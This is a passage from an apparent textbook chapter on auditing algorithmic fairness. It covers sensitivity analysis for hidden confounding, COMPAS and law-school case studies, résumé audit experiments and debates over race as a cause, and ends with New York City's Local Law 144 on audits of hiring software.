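The range for the direct effect of sex in Berkeley's department A is too wide for most people to act on, because the admissions figures put almost no limit on the influence of hidden factors. A single figure is easier to use, but it usually assumes that there are no hidden factors. A sensitivity analysis is a compromise in which the auditor states how wrong the graph might be, for example by limiting the strength of a hidden confounder, and then computes the worst result that an error of that size could produce.

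Kilbertus and colleagues trace the idea back to Jerome Cornfield's work on whether a hidden factor could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. The same reasoning applies to lending. Suppose a lender's scores for disabled applicants average 12 points below everyone else's, and the lender blames childhood poverty, which nobody recorded. If growing up poor lowers a score by 20 points, it would have to be 60 percentage points more common among disabled applicants to explain the whole gap (20 × 0.6 = 12). If experts find a difference that large implausible, poverty can't be the whole explanation.

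When a model passes because the measured effect is zero, the auditor has to ask instead how large a penalty a plausible hidden factor could conceal, such as the greater age of disabled applicants. If being over 50 adds 20 points to a score, and disabled applicants are 25 percentage points more likely to be over 50, the age difference could conceal a 5-point penalty. An age difference of that size is quite believable, so this pass is weaker evidence than the failure in the first case.

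### Correlated noise in the law school model

Kilbertus and colleagues designed their 2019 analysis for counterfactual fairness and tried it first on the law school records. Their graph has arrows from race (A) to college grades (G) and entrance exam score (L), and from college grades to exam score:

G = f(A) + ε_G

L = h(A, G) + ε_L

In the guessed model, which they call Model A, the two noise terms are independent. Model B has the same arrows, but its noise terms have a correlation p, as they might if unrecorded private tutoring raised both grades and exam scores. The analysis takes six steps:

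1. Fit Model A to the records and compute each student's noise terms.
2. Train a predictor of first-year law grades that uses only those noise terms. They are not descendants of race, so the predictor is counterfactually fair under Model A.
3. Choose a value for p and fit Model B to the same records.
4. Use Model B to compute the college grades and exam score each student would have had if their race had been different.
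5. Give these to the predictor, which still uses Model A's equations to turn them into noise terms.
6. Square the change in each student's prediction and average the squares.

If Model A were right, step 5 would return the noise terms from step 1, no prediction would change, and the result would be zero. Otherwise the result measures how unfair the supposedly fair predictor is under Model B. The auditor repeats the calculation for larger correlations, up to some limit. The auditor can also start with the largest acceptable unfairness, find the weakest correlation that produces it, and ask experts whether hidden confounding that strong is plausible.

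The records can't determine p in this model, because a strong hidden cause with a weak arrow from college grades to exam score can produce the same data as a weak hidden cause with a strong arrow.

The second test used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The researchers averaged answers on a five-point scale into scores for satisfaction with the organisation, the manager and the job, and used these scores to predict employees' overall health. Three noise terms require three correlations, and some combinations are impossible. If one noise term has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two, those two must also be correlated. The researchers therefore used an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the correlations to increase the unfairness. This search can stop at a combination that is worse than similar combinations but not the worst overall, so the true worst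 case may be higher than the one found.

### A reassuring result

In both tests, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, levelled off, then rose again near the end of the range. On the law school records, it stayed roughly flat between correlations of about 0.1 and 0.9. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones.

Even at its worst, the predictor scored better than two baselines that ignored the graph, one using every variable, including race, and the other using everything except race. This suggests that a causal method can still be useful when its graph is wrong.

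However, the researchers computed the baselines' unfairness differently. They measured how far each baseline's predictions were from the fair predictor's for the same students, without changing anyone's race. By this measure, a baseline counts as unfair whenever it disagrees with the fair predictor, even if the disagreement has nothing to do with race.

The measure can also understate unfairness. Suppose a baseline copies the fair predictor but adds half a point for students of one race and subtracts half a point for the other. Every prediction is 0.5 away from the fair one, which gives an unfairness of 0.25. But changing a student's race would move the prediction by a full point, which gives an unfairness of 1. In a simple linear model, the baseline that uses race differs from the fair predictor in this way, so a like-for-like comparison would probably have made that baseline look worse.

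A more serious limitation is that the hidden confounding in these tests could do very little harm. Suppose Model A is

G = 2A + ε_G

L = A + G + ε_L

and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1. The following version of Model B fits the same records equally well:

G = 2A + ε_G

L = 2A + 0.5G + (0.5ε_G + ε_L)

The noise in the second equation now has a correlation of about 0.45 with the noise in the first. The arrow from college grades to exam score is half as strong, and the direct effect of race on the exam is twice as large. But changing A from 0 to 1 still raises college grades by 2 and the exam score by 3 in both models (1 + 2 in the first, and 2 + 0.5 × 2 in the second). Each student has the same counterfactual record under both models, so the predictor's unfairness under Model B is zero.

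The same argument works for curved relationships if the noise is normal and the equations are flexible enough. Nothing hidden influences race in these tests, so the records determine race's total effect on each score. The confounder only changes how much of that effect passes through college grades, so most of the unfairness the researchers measured probably came from other sources, such as the penalty they placed on large coefficients. They suspect that a slight misfit caused the first rise on the law school records and that numerical instability caused the last.

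Correlated noise is more dangerous when the graph has no direct arrow from race to exam score. Suppose race affects the exam score only through grades, so that L = 0.5G + (0.5ε_G + ε_L), and the two racial groups are equally large. An auditor who assumes independent noise will estimate the effect of grades at 0.75 instead of 0.5, because the hidden cause inflates it. The auditor's estimated noise term, L − 0.75G, then falls by 0.5 when A changes from 0 to 1, so a predictor that uses it is unfair. In this case the auditor could notice the problem, because the average of this term would also differ by 0.5 between the two groups.

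### Hidden factors linked to the protected attribute

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that the earlier analysis allowed hidden confounding only among variables other than the protected attribute. They start from the standard fairness model and allow hidden factors to link the protected attribute separately to the outcome, the mediators and the recorded confounders.

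The number Γ (gamma) measures how strongly a hidden factor is linked to group membership, and it is 1 if there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, knowing the hidden factor for a person could at most double or halve the odds that they belong to a particular group. Suppose half of all defendants are non-white, and 30% of all defendants grew up in unstable housing. With Γ = 2, the share of non-white defendants who grew up in unstable housing could be anything from 20% to 40%.

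Schröder and colleagues derive the highest and lowest possible values of the direct, indirect and spurious effects for a chosen Γ. These bounds contain the true effects only if Γ is at least as large as the real confounding requires. In their simulations, the true effects fell outside the bounds when Γ was too low.

They also trained predictors on simulated data with a hidden link between the protected attribute and the outcome. The table gives the range for each effect in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

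| How the researchers trained the predictor | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 6 to 14 | −25 to −14 | −2 to 1 |
| To be fair, assuming no hidden confounding | 5 to 6 | −4 to −2 | 0 |
| To be fair in the worst case | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | 0 |

The second row is an example of false assurance. The training was supposed to remove all three effects, so a developer who trusted the assumption would have expected a direct effect near zero. But the direct effect had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, so some of these predictors may have been nearly fair.

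Schröder and colleagues then used a US survey of inmates to predict the prison sentences of drug offenders. A standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while their worst-case method predicted similar sentences for both groups. This result is harder to interpret than the simulation because nobody knows the true effects. The overall gap between two groups combines the direct, indirect and spurious effects, so any method that pushes all three towards zero will bring the averages together. A developer could have made the averages similar by imposing demographic parity, without a graph or a value for Γ.

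### COMPAS with unlimited hidden confounding

An auditor who doesn't know what limit to put on the confounding can allow any amount of it. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* describes how to do this for variables with few possible values. The graph shows where hidden common causes may act, and an algorithm samples thousands of models that fit both the graph and the records. This is feasible because a hidden cause with a limited number of states can reproduce any possible pattern, and 17 states are enough for four yes-or-no variables.

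The researchers tested the method on 50,000 simulated records, and the ranges contained the true effects. They then applied it to COMPAS, using a graph they built with a causal discovery algorithm and their own background knowledge. The table shows how many percentage points race, age and sex each contribute to differences in the chance of a risk score above 5. Each range contains the middle 95% of the sampled results.

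| Comparison | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American defendants and all others | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 | 25 |
| Defendants over 30 and under 30 | −45 to −3 | −11 to −4 | −26 to 32 | −20 |
| Men and women | 0 | −2 to 17 | −13 to 15 | 6 |

The graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects of race are exactly zero, and no hidden confounder, however strong, could have changed that. The researchers conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness with respect to race. Yet Plečko and Bareinboim attributed about 14 of the 17.5 points of a similar gap in the same court records to direct and indirect effects of race. Bareinboim is an author of both studies. The two studies define the racial groups and the predictions differently, but the choice of graph probably explains most of the disagreement.

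The narrow range for the spurious effect of race is also less informative than it looks. If race has no effect on the score, the whole gap must be spurious, so the range mainly reflects chance variation in the gap. It doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the gap is spurious.

The researchers argue that the spurious effect should count as racial bias, because a scoring tool could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against African-American defendants. They also warn that their findings depend on the graph, and that another discovery algorithm might have produced a slightly different one. But someone who read only the verdict on counterfactual fairness would get false assurance, and the range of zero to zero would make that verdict seem certain.

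In the other rows, by contrast, the spurious effect of sex could be negative or positive, and the spurious effect of age covers a range of 58 points. These ranges leave out the most extreme 5% of the sampled models, so they don't show the worst case. Many models fit the records equally well, so which ones count as extreme depends partly on how the algorithm samples them. An auditor who wants the worst case can report the highest and lowest results instead, which widens the ranges.

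### Being fair under every candidate graph

Hidden confounders are only one kind of error. When experts disagree about the arrows themselves, a developer can try to satisfy all of them. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, proposed this in the same year that they introduced counterfactual fairness. The developer lists several candidate models and requires that changing a person's protected attribute should move the prediction by no more than a tolerance ε under each of them:

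|Ŷ(A←a) − Ŷ(A←a′)| ≤ ε

An algorithm then searches for an accurate predictor that meets all these conditions. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) uses the same tolerance as a practical measure of fairness.

The employer's test shows why some tolerance is necessary. Suppose one expert believes the test gives men two extra points (X = 2A + U), and another believes it is neutral (X = U). The employer considers predictors of the form Ŷ = wX + vA. Changing A from 0 to 1 moves the prediction by 2w + v if the first expert is right, and by v if the second is. Both changes are zero only if w and v are both zero, and that predictor does not use the test.

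With a tolerance of 0.5, the employer can use Ŷ = 0.5X − 0.5A. Changing A then changes the prediction by 0.5 in the first model and by −0.5 in the second. If the employer only ranks applicants, this is equivalent to subtracting one point from each man's test score, which is halfway between what the two experts would recommend.

This protects applicants if either expert is right, but both could be wrong. If the test gives men four extra points, changing A moves the prediction by 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is three times the tolerance. Russell and colleagues' method removes the need to pick one model, but someone still has to write a list that includes the true model or one close to it.

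Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, combine experts' graphs into one, for example by majority vote on each arrow. They then remove the protected attribute and all its descendants, or do the removal first and the voting second. Voting on arrows can produce nonsense. Suppose three experts each draw two arrows among education, income and health:

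- The first thinks education affects income, and income affects health.
- The second thinks income affects health, and health affects education.
- The third thinks health affects education, and education affects income.

Each arrow gets two votes out of three, but together they form a loop, which a causal graph can't contain. Zennaro and Ivanovska avoid this by adding the arrows closest to the prediction first and skipping any that would complete a loop. Voting also gives weaker protection than satisfying every expert. If only one expert in three has noticed that sex affects a test score, the majority will outvote them and the combined graph will omit that arrow, as the auditor's graph did in the employer example.

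### Working from a partly known graph

A causal discovery algorithm, rather than experts, can supply the candidate graphs. Valério and colleagues audited with a collection of such graphs, and Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, use such a collection to build predictors. Their method sorts variables by whether they are descendants of the protected attribute in every equivalent graph, in none, or in only some. A cautious developer uses only the variables that are never descendants, while a less cautious one also uses the uncertain ones to gain accuracy.

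Zuo and colleagues prove that no variable is doubtful if nothing in the graph causes the protected attribute. Every undirected link to the attribute must then point away from it, and this determines enough of the other arrows to identify the attribute's descendants. The assumption is reasonable for sex, since a person's education or salary can't change the sex they were born with. It is questionable for disability. In the lending example, it would rule out the possibility that manual work disabled some applicants, so the developer would treat occupation as an effect of disability and discard it. The lender would lose a variable that may be fair to use, though the mistake wouldn't hide discrimination.

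The researchers tested the method on 100 random graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows each. The table shows the average change in the predictions when the protected attribute changed. For the first column, the researchers gave the method the correct class of equivalent graphs. For the second, an algorithm had to learn the class from 1,000 simulated records.

| Variables used | Correct class given | Class learned from data |
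|---|---|---|
| All except the protected attribute | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| Never descendants, plus doubtful ones | 0.023 | 0.084 |
| Never descendants only | 0 | 0.079 |
| True non-descendants | 0 | 0 |

With the correct class, the cautious method was perfectly fair, but its typical prediction error was 1.137, compared with 0.637 for the predictor that used everything except the protected attribute. When the algorithm learned the class, about two fifths of the unfairness returned. The less cautious method's unfairness was nearly four times as high when the class was learned, although Zuo and colleagues describe its results as not much different in the two settings. The method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders or selection bias, and these simulations had neither.

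They also predicted the mathematics grades of 395 school students. Using a graph learned from the data, they identified four variables as descendants of sex: study time, going out with friends, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. A predictor without these four was almost as accurate as one that used everything except sex (a typical error of 3.51 versus 3.48). Its measured unfairness was zero, but that result was almost guaranteed because the researchers had generated the counterfactual students from the same learned graph.

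### Group metrics are fragile too

Auditors who give up on causal graphs still have to trust their data. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, applied sensitivity analysis to ordinary group metrics, which compare results between groups without asking what caused them. They considered three problems with the data:

- The recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the one that matters, as when an auditor uses arrests to measure crime.
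- The records may cover only some of the people affected.
- The institution's other policies may influence the outcome. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default.

All the benchmark datasets they examined that involve a real decision had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

They trained three kinds of classifier to satisfy six group metrics on 14 datasets, and calculated how unfair each classifier could be if the data were slightly wrong. Demographic parity was the most robust. Metrics that also use the recorded outcome were much more fragile, including equalised odds, which requires each group to have the same false positive and false negative rates. When a classifier was trained on the Adult records to satisfy equalised odds, errors in up to 5% of the outcomes, together with up to 5% of the population missing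 from the data, were enough to allow the largest unfairness the metric can register.

Such small errors matter because error rates often depend on small groups. Suppose the records cover 1,000 women, of whom 100 are listed as having high incomes, and a classifier misses 20 of those 100. Its false negative rate for women appears to be 20%. Now suppose another 50 of the women, 5% of the total, also have high incomes that the records don't show, and the classifier misses them all. The true rate is 70 out of 150, or 47%. If the rate for men really is 20%, the rates look equal in the records but actually differ by 27 points. These mistakes would not affect demographic parity, which depends only on the classifier's decisions.

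### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The assumptions behind a range can make it too narrow. Fawkes and colleagues found an extreme case when they examined how unrecorded crimes affect the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders not flagged) of a predictor trained on the COMPAS records. They first assumed that every recorded offence really happened. When they also assumed that, among reoffenders of the same race, being caught is unrelated to anything else about the person, the range shrank to a single number, regardless of how many crimes went unrecorded.

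The second assumption is that the people who were caught are a random sample of all reoffenders of their race. Suppose 1,000 people in one group reoffend, the police catch 500 of them, and the tool had missed 30% of those 500. Under the assumption, it must also have missed 30% of the other 500. But if the police mostly catch people in heavily patrolled areas, and the tool gives those people higher scores, it might have missed 70% of the others, which would make the true miss rate for the group 50%.

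Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis "dangerously misleading". They advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and then add others, to show which ones narrow the range. In the COMPAS analysis, this would have shown that the zeros for race depended on assuming no arrow from race to the score. Allowing that arrow would have turned the zeros into ranges.

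The ranges that these methods report do not account for many errors. The analysis of the law school model lets the noise terms correlate but keeps every arrow fixed. The bounds for hidden links to the protected attribute still assume that variables are correctly divided into mediators and confounders. Neither method accounts for selection into the dataset, which can make a fair admissions rule look biased or a biased one look fair.

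An institution that sees the results before choosing the limit can also pick the largest correlation or Γ that still lets it pass. An auditor could prevent this by fixing the limit in advance, or by basing it on the effect of a recorded variable. If leaving out applicants' ages would change the odds of disability by a factor of 1.5, for example, a lender would need a good reason to claim that no unrecorded factor could have as strong an effect.

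A range too wide to support a verdict can still show an auditor what to investigate, such as whether the lender's applicants became disabled before or after they started their jobs.

If no such information is available, the verdict depends on the burden of proof. The indirect effect of being male on the COMPAS score is between −2 and 17 points. A regulator who requires proof that the effect is smaller than 5 points would reject the tool, while one who requires proof that it is larger than 5 points would allow it.

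## Randomised field tests: checking for discrimination with matched applications

An experiment can answer some questions that existing records leave open. Researchers send employers fictitious job applications that match except for a randomly assigned signal of race, sex or age, such as the applicant's name. They then compare how often each group gets a callback, usually an invitation to interview.

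Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers, randomly assigning each résumé a typically white or typically African-American name. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American names.

Random assignment removes much of the need for a causal graph. Only chance influences the name, so no hidden confounder can link it to the callback. The callback can't influence the name, because the researchers choose the name before any employer sees it. Because the researchers invent the applicants, selection can't distort the comparison as it could with the law school records. The ignorability assumption therefore holds by design, and the difference in callback rates estimates the effect of the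 name without adjustment. Pearl's imagined experiment for Berkeley, in which women state on the form that they are men, relies on similar reasoning.

The result is still an average over employers. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, re-examined three such experiments and found that the callback gap varied widely between jobs, with a standard deviation about twice the mean. That could happen if a fifth of employers had a gap of 15 percentage points and the rest had none. The mean gap would then be 3 points, although no employer would have a gap of that size.

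*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies the same design to hiring software. An auditor can submit the same résumé to software twice under different names, whereas a recruiter might notice the duplicate.

### Classifiers trained on biased callbacks

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers using data from a hiring experiment that had tested employers. Neumark, Burn and Button (2015) ran that experiment, reported in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, to study age discrimination in retail sales, administrative, janitorial and security jobs. They sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings in 11 American cities, with applicants aged about 30, 50 or 65. Callback rates were 18% lower for the middle group and 35% lower for the oldest group than for the youngest. Neumark and colleagues found strong evidence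 of discrimination against older women but considerably less against older men.

Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups. They trained random forests and neural networks to predict callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its recruiters' decisions. Employers had called back about 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones. Each classifier recommended the 16% of résumés it rated highest. The researchers compared three ways of preparing the data:

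- Leave the data unchanged.
- Equalise the callback rates in the training data by randomly deleting older applicants who received no callback. This is a common fairness intervention.
- Repair the labels, meaning the recorded callbacks. An algorithm looks for applicants whose result probably depended on age. It changes some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the rates are equal.

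To find those applicants, a random forest predicted each person's chance of a callback at their original age and at the other age, with the rest of the résumé unchanged. With ordinary records, this would be the naive counterfactual, which assumes that age affects nothing else. Here that assumption was roughly true because the experimenters wrote the résumés themselves. But a convincing résumé for a 65-year-old needs a longer work history than one for a 30-year-old, so the experimenters still had to decide what counted as the same résumé.

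### Why biased labels can make a model look fair

The researchers measured fairness with the false positive rate, here the share of applicants without a callback whom the classifier recommended. If the rate is higher for younger applicants, the classifier appears to favour them.

Employers' decisions are a poor guide to who deserved a callback. Suppose an employer calls back a young applicant only because of their age. If the classifier recommends that applicant too, its recommendation counts as correct. If it recommends an older applicant whom the employer rejected because of age, its recommendation counts as a mistake. Both scoring errors make the classifier look less biased against older people than it is.

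Sariola and colleagues give an example with 20 wrong labels in each age group. The classifier had recommended 15 of the 20 younger applicants who owed their callbacks to age, and 15 of the 20 older applicants who owed their rejections to it. Its recommendations are the same in both columns:

| False positives | Employers' labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants | 30 of 100 (30%) | 45 of 120 (37.5%) |
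| Older applicants | 20 of 100 (20%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) |
| Gap | 10 points | 31.25 points |

### How far the measurements disagreed

Without any intervention, the random forest's false positive rate was about 3.8 points higher for younger applicants. Equalising the callback rates appeared to remove and even reverse this bias, until the researchers repaired the test labels. The table gives the gap in percentage points for classifiers trained on equalised data, where positive figures mean bias against older applicants.

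| Data | Classifier | Employers' labels | Repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Random forest | −3.1 | 4.2 |
| Discrimination roughly doubled | Random forest | −3.8 | 13.3 |
| Spanish far more common among the young | Random forest | −8 | 14.5 |
| Spanish far more common among the young | Neural network | −11 | 27 |

On the original data with repaired labels, the neural network's gap was 9.5 points. Repairing the training labels as well reduced the random forest's gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points and slightly lowered its accuracy. The smaller gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same algorithm repaired the labels in both the training and the test data.

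The results show that a fairness metric can change sign when the labels change, but they don't establish how large the hidden bias was. The published callback counts imply that the repair should change about 408 labels in each group:

(2,505 − 408) / 13,401 ≈ (3,587 + 408) / 25,532 ≈ 15.6%

Even if the classifier had recommended every one of those applicants, the changes could have moved the gap by at most 5.5 points. The random forest's reported gap moved by 7.3 points, from −3.1 to 4.2. If the counts are right, something besides the labels must have differed between the two tests.

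The printed algorithm also seems to choose the wrong older applicants. It relabels those whose chances would rise least if they were younger, when it should relabel those whose chances would rise most, since those applicants probably missed a callback because of their age. The applicants it selects may often be people the classifier already recommends, in which case relabelling them would lower the older group's false positive rate and widen the gap.

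Randomisation allows a simpler check that needs no labels. The younger and older résumés are equally good on average, so a classifier that treats age as irrelevant should recommend about the same share of each. Among the roughly 84% of applicants who received no callback, the random forest trained on equalised data recommended older people more often, so it probably recommended them slightly more often overall. It could still have picked the wrong older people, and the repaired labels are meant to detect that. But Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the applicants' true quality, so they can't confirm that the repaired labels are fair.

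The Spanish test is even harder to interpret. The researchers deleted résumés until 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers favoured, to imitate the selection bias in ordinary hiring records. Because the younger applicants were now more likely to have this skill, equal callback rates were no longer an obvious standard of fairness, but the repair still imposed them. *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) describes a related test in which one group really was better qualified, and popular interventions that equalise outcomes began to create discrimination.

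### Names that signal class

With random assignment, chance alone determines which name an application carries, but employers may infer several things from that name. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues asked 11,530 people about 1,000 names in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022). Respondents tended to think people with typically Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with typically white names. In one of the five surveys, respondents were also told what degree the person had. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the difference was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

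Suppose an employer calls back 12% of applicants who seem white and middle-class. The rate falls by 2 percentage points if the applicant seems Black and by 3 if they seem working-class, so applicants whose names signal both have a callback rate of 7%. An auditor who assumes that names signal only race will report that seeming Black lowers the callback rate by 5 points, when it lowers it by only 2. The experiment has measured the effect of the name correctly, but the auditor's graph leaves out the path from name to perceived class to callback. This is the same mistake as leaving out the arrow from sex to test score.

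The same omission can hide discrimination. If the auditor compares a middle-class Black name with a working-class white one, the Black name gets 10% and the white name 9%. The employer appears to favour Black applicants slightly, even though it penalises them for their race.

Choosing better names is difficult because the two signals tend to occur together. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that people were more likely to perceive a name as Black if it was popular with less educated Black mothers (DaShawn, Tanisha) than if it was popular with highly educated ones (Jalen, Nia). Results may therefore depend on which names researchers pick. This might help explain why a later résumé experiment by Deming and colleagues, which also varied names, did not reproduce the 2004 result, a puzzle Simonsohn (2016) discusses in *Greg vs. Jamal*.

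The class signal sometimes seems to make little difference. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that employers were inferring class. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, re-analysed an experiment that sent 6,951 emails to American state legislators under 123 names. They used voter records to estimate the income, education, housing and turnout of real people with each name. If legislators cared about these traits, emails sent under the names of better-off people should have received more replies than emails sent under other names of the same race. Butler and Homola found no such pattern. Race explained about 11% of the variation in white legislators' response rates, while the average social or political measure explained less than 1%.

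This is reassuring about legislators, but employers may have more reason to care about class. Each name's response rate also came from only 51 to 66 emails, so chance could have hidden a modest effect. Voter records show who has a name but not what other people imagine about that person, which is what Crabtree and colleagues measured. They admit, though, that their surveys asked people to think about class, which a busy recruiter might never do.

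### One stage of a decision

An experiment that ends with the callback can't detect discrimination later in the process. Suppose an employer interviews 10% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, then hires half of the white interviewees and a fifth of the Black ones. Callback rates are equal, but white applicants are two and a half times as likely to get the job. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) cites a study that reports "Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback" in its title.

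Researchers give both applicants the same degree and experience, so the test also can't show whether schools or earlier employers treated one group worse. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, point out that anti-discrimination law often leaves out this earlier treatment too. An employer who selects people by educational achievements that the job requires, without regard to race, is not liable for earlier discrimination in education. An experiment can therefore clear an employer legally while the hiring process still passes on the effects of unequal schooling.

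An audit's starting point affects what it can find. Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe interviewers who give women unfairly low scores. An auditor who compares men and women with the same score may find no bias in the final decision, because the bias is already in the score. An auditor who starts before the interview can detect the interviewers' bias, but usually has fewer variables to make the two groups comparable.

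### Can race be a cause?

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a counterfactual test of whether race caused worse treatment, in which a person's race is changed and everything else is kept the same. Some critics object to the idea of changing race alone. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong, and not only because changing someone's race is impossible in practice. On this view, the test treats race as a trait like skin colour that could be switched while the rest of a person's life stayed the same, whereas race consists largely of how a society treats and ranks people.

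The philosopher Lily Hu illustrates the difficulty in a passage that Jessica Hullman quotes in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*. Jamal is a Black school pupil with a grade average of 3.7, and Hu asks who his white counterpart, Greg, would be. Greg might have the same average at the same school, a 3.9 there if white pupils tend to get higher grades, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. An employer who calls back everyone above 3.8 treats Jamal the same as the Greg with a 3.7 and worse than the other two.

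Other philosophers defend the view that race is a cause. In *Is race a cause?*, Marcellesi (2013) argues that the standard case against this view relies on two false premises, and that nobody can explain racial discrimination without assuming that race is a cause.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid part of the dispute by studying perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. A researcher can't change an applicant's race, but can change what a recruiter believes about it when opening the application. Anything settled before that moment stays fixed, so the researcher doesn't need to imagine the applicant growing up as a different race.

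Rahmattalabi and Xiang bring this approach to machine learning and ask auditors to state when the change happens and what it is, such as a different name or postcode. They also list assumptions that remain, including that the treatment of one applicant doesn't affect another. This assumption could fail if, for example, a recruiter who has just seen three excellent women thinks better of the fourth or decides to give the next man a chance.

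Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that the perception of race is complex too, because it brings beliefs about class, neighbourhood and criminal record that affect how people interpret everything else. They discuss psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if a Black person did the pushing. A prosecutor may likewise be surprised that a Black defendant has no previous arrests but not that a white defendant has none, so giving both defendants the same file does not make the prosecutor see them as alike.

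They conclude that researchers have to make a moral decision about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. Suppose the police arrest Black people twice as often for the same conduct, so that a Black defendant with two arrests has behaved like a white defendant with one. A prosecutor charges everyone who has at least two arrests. The prosecutor treats defendants with the same number of arrests equally, but charges some Black defendants and not white defendants who behaved the same way.

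The class signal in names raises the same issue. Crabtree and colleagues say that researchers could treat it as a flaw and look for names that differ only in the race they suggest. But if employers discriminate partly by assuming that Black people are poor, removing the class signal means the experiment misses some of the discrimination it was meant to measure. The right choice of names depends on what the researcher wants to know.

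### What would make a graph correct

If Greiner and Rubin are right, a graph can be correct only for a particular question about who perceives what, through which signal, and when. The applicant's education is already fixed in a graph of how a recruiter reacts to a name, but it is a descendant of race in a graph that starts at birth. Both graphs could be correct, and an employer could pass an audit with the first and fail with the second without anyone making a factual mistake. A graph that contains "race" with no time or signal attached is too vague to be right or wrong. A matched-application experiment can check the arrow from the name to the callback, but none of the arrows that lead up to the application.

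Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that an auditor could get every arrow right and still have the wrong variables. Using separate variables for race and arrest record means assuming that an arrest means the same thing whatever the person's race. Researchers can partly test this assumption by measuring what people infer from perceived race, as Crabtree and colleagues did with names. But no measurement can show which differences an employer or prosecutor ought to ignore, and someone has to defend a view about that before a graph can be correct for judging discrimination.

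The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't reject experiments or dispute the moral conclusions that people have drawn from much of this work, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. Their disagreement with the perception view matters most when callback rates are equal. On the perception view, equal rates are evidence that employers did not, on average, discriminate at that stage in response to that signal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would first ask why applicants with identical résumés should count as equals when they may have faced very different obstacles in earning them.

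## Observation of audits in use: New York City's hiring law

New York City requires employers to audit certain hiring software for bias every year and publish the results, so outsiders can see how audits work in practice. These audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. They use no causal graph, so they can't provide an example of a wrong arrow making a discriminatory system look fair, but they are relevant to the wider concern that audits create unwarranted trust.

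### What the law requires

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day.

The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer combines a tool's score with an interview and a reference. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but the same tool isn't covered if all three count equally.

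The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio compares each group with the one that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

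American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The ratio for women in the example is just above 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### Audits that never appear

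Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Wright and colleagues argue that these numbers can't show whether employers are widely disobeying the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law. It might also have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or commissioned one and kept it private to limit its legal risk. Only the last is plainly a breach, and outsiders can't tell the cases apart. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many others are breaking the law.

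Employers have reasons not to publish their audit results. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost an employer far more than the largest fine for not publishing, $547,500 for a full year.

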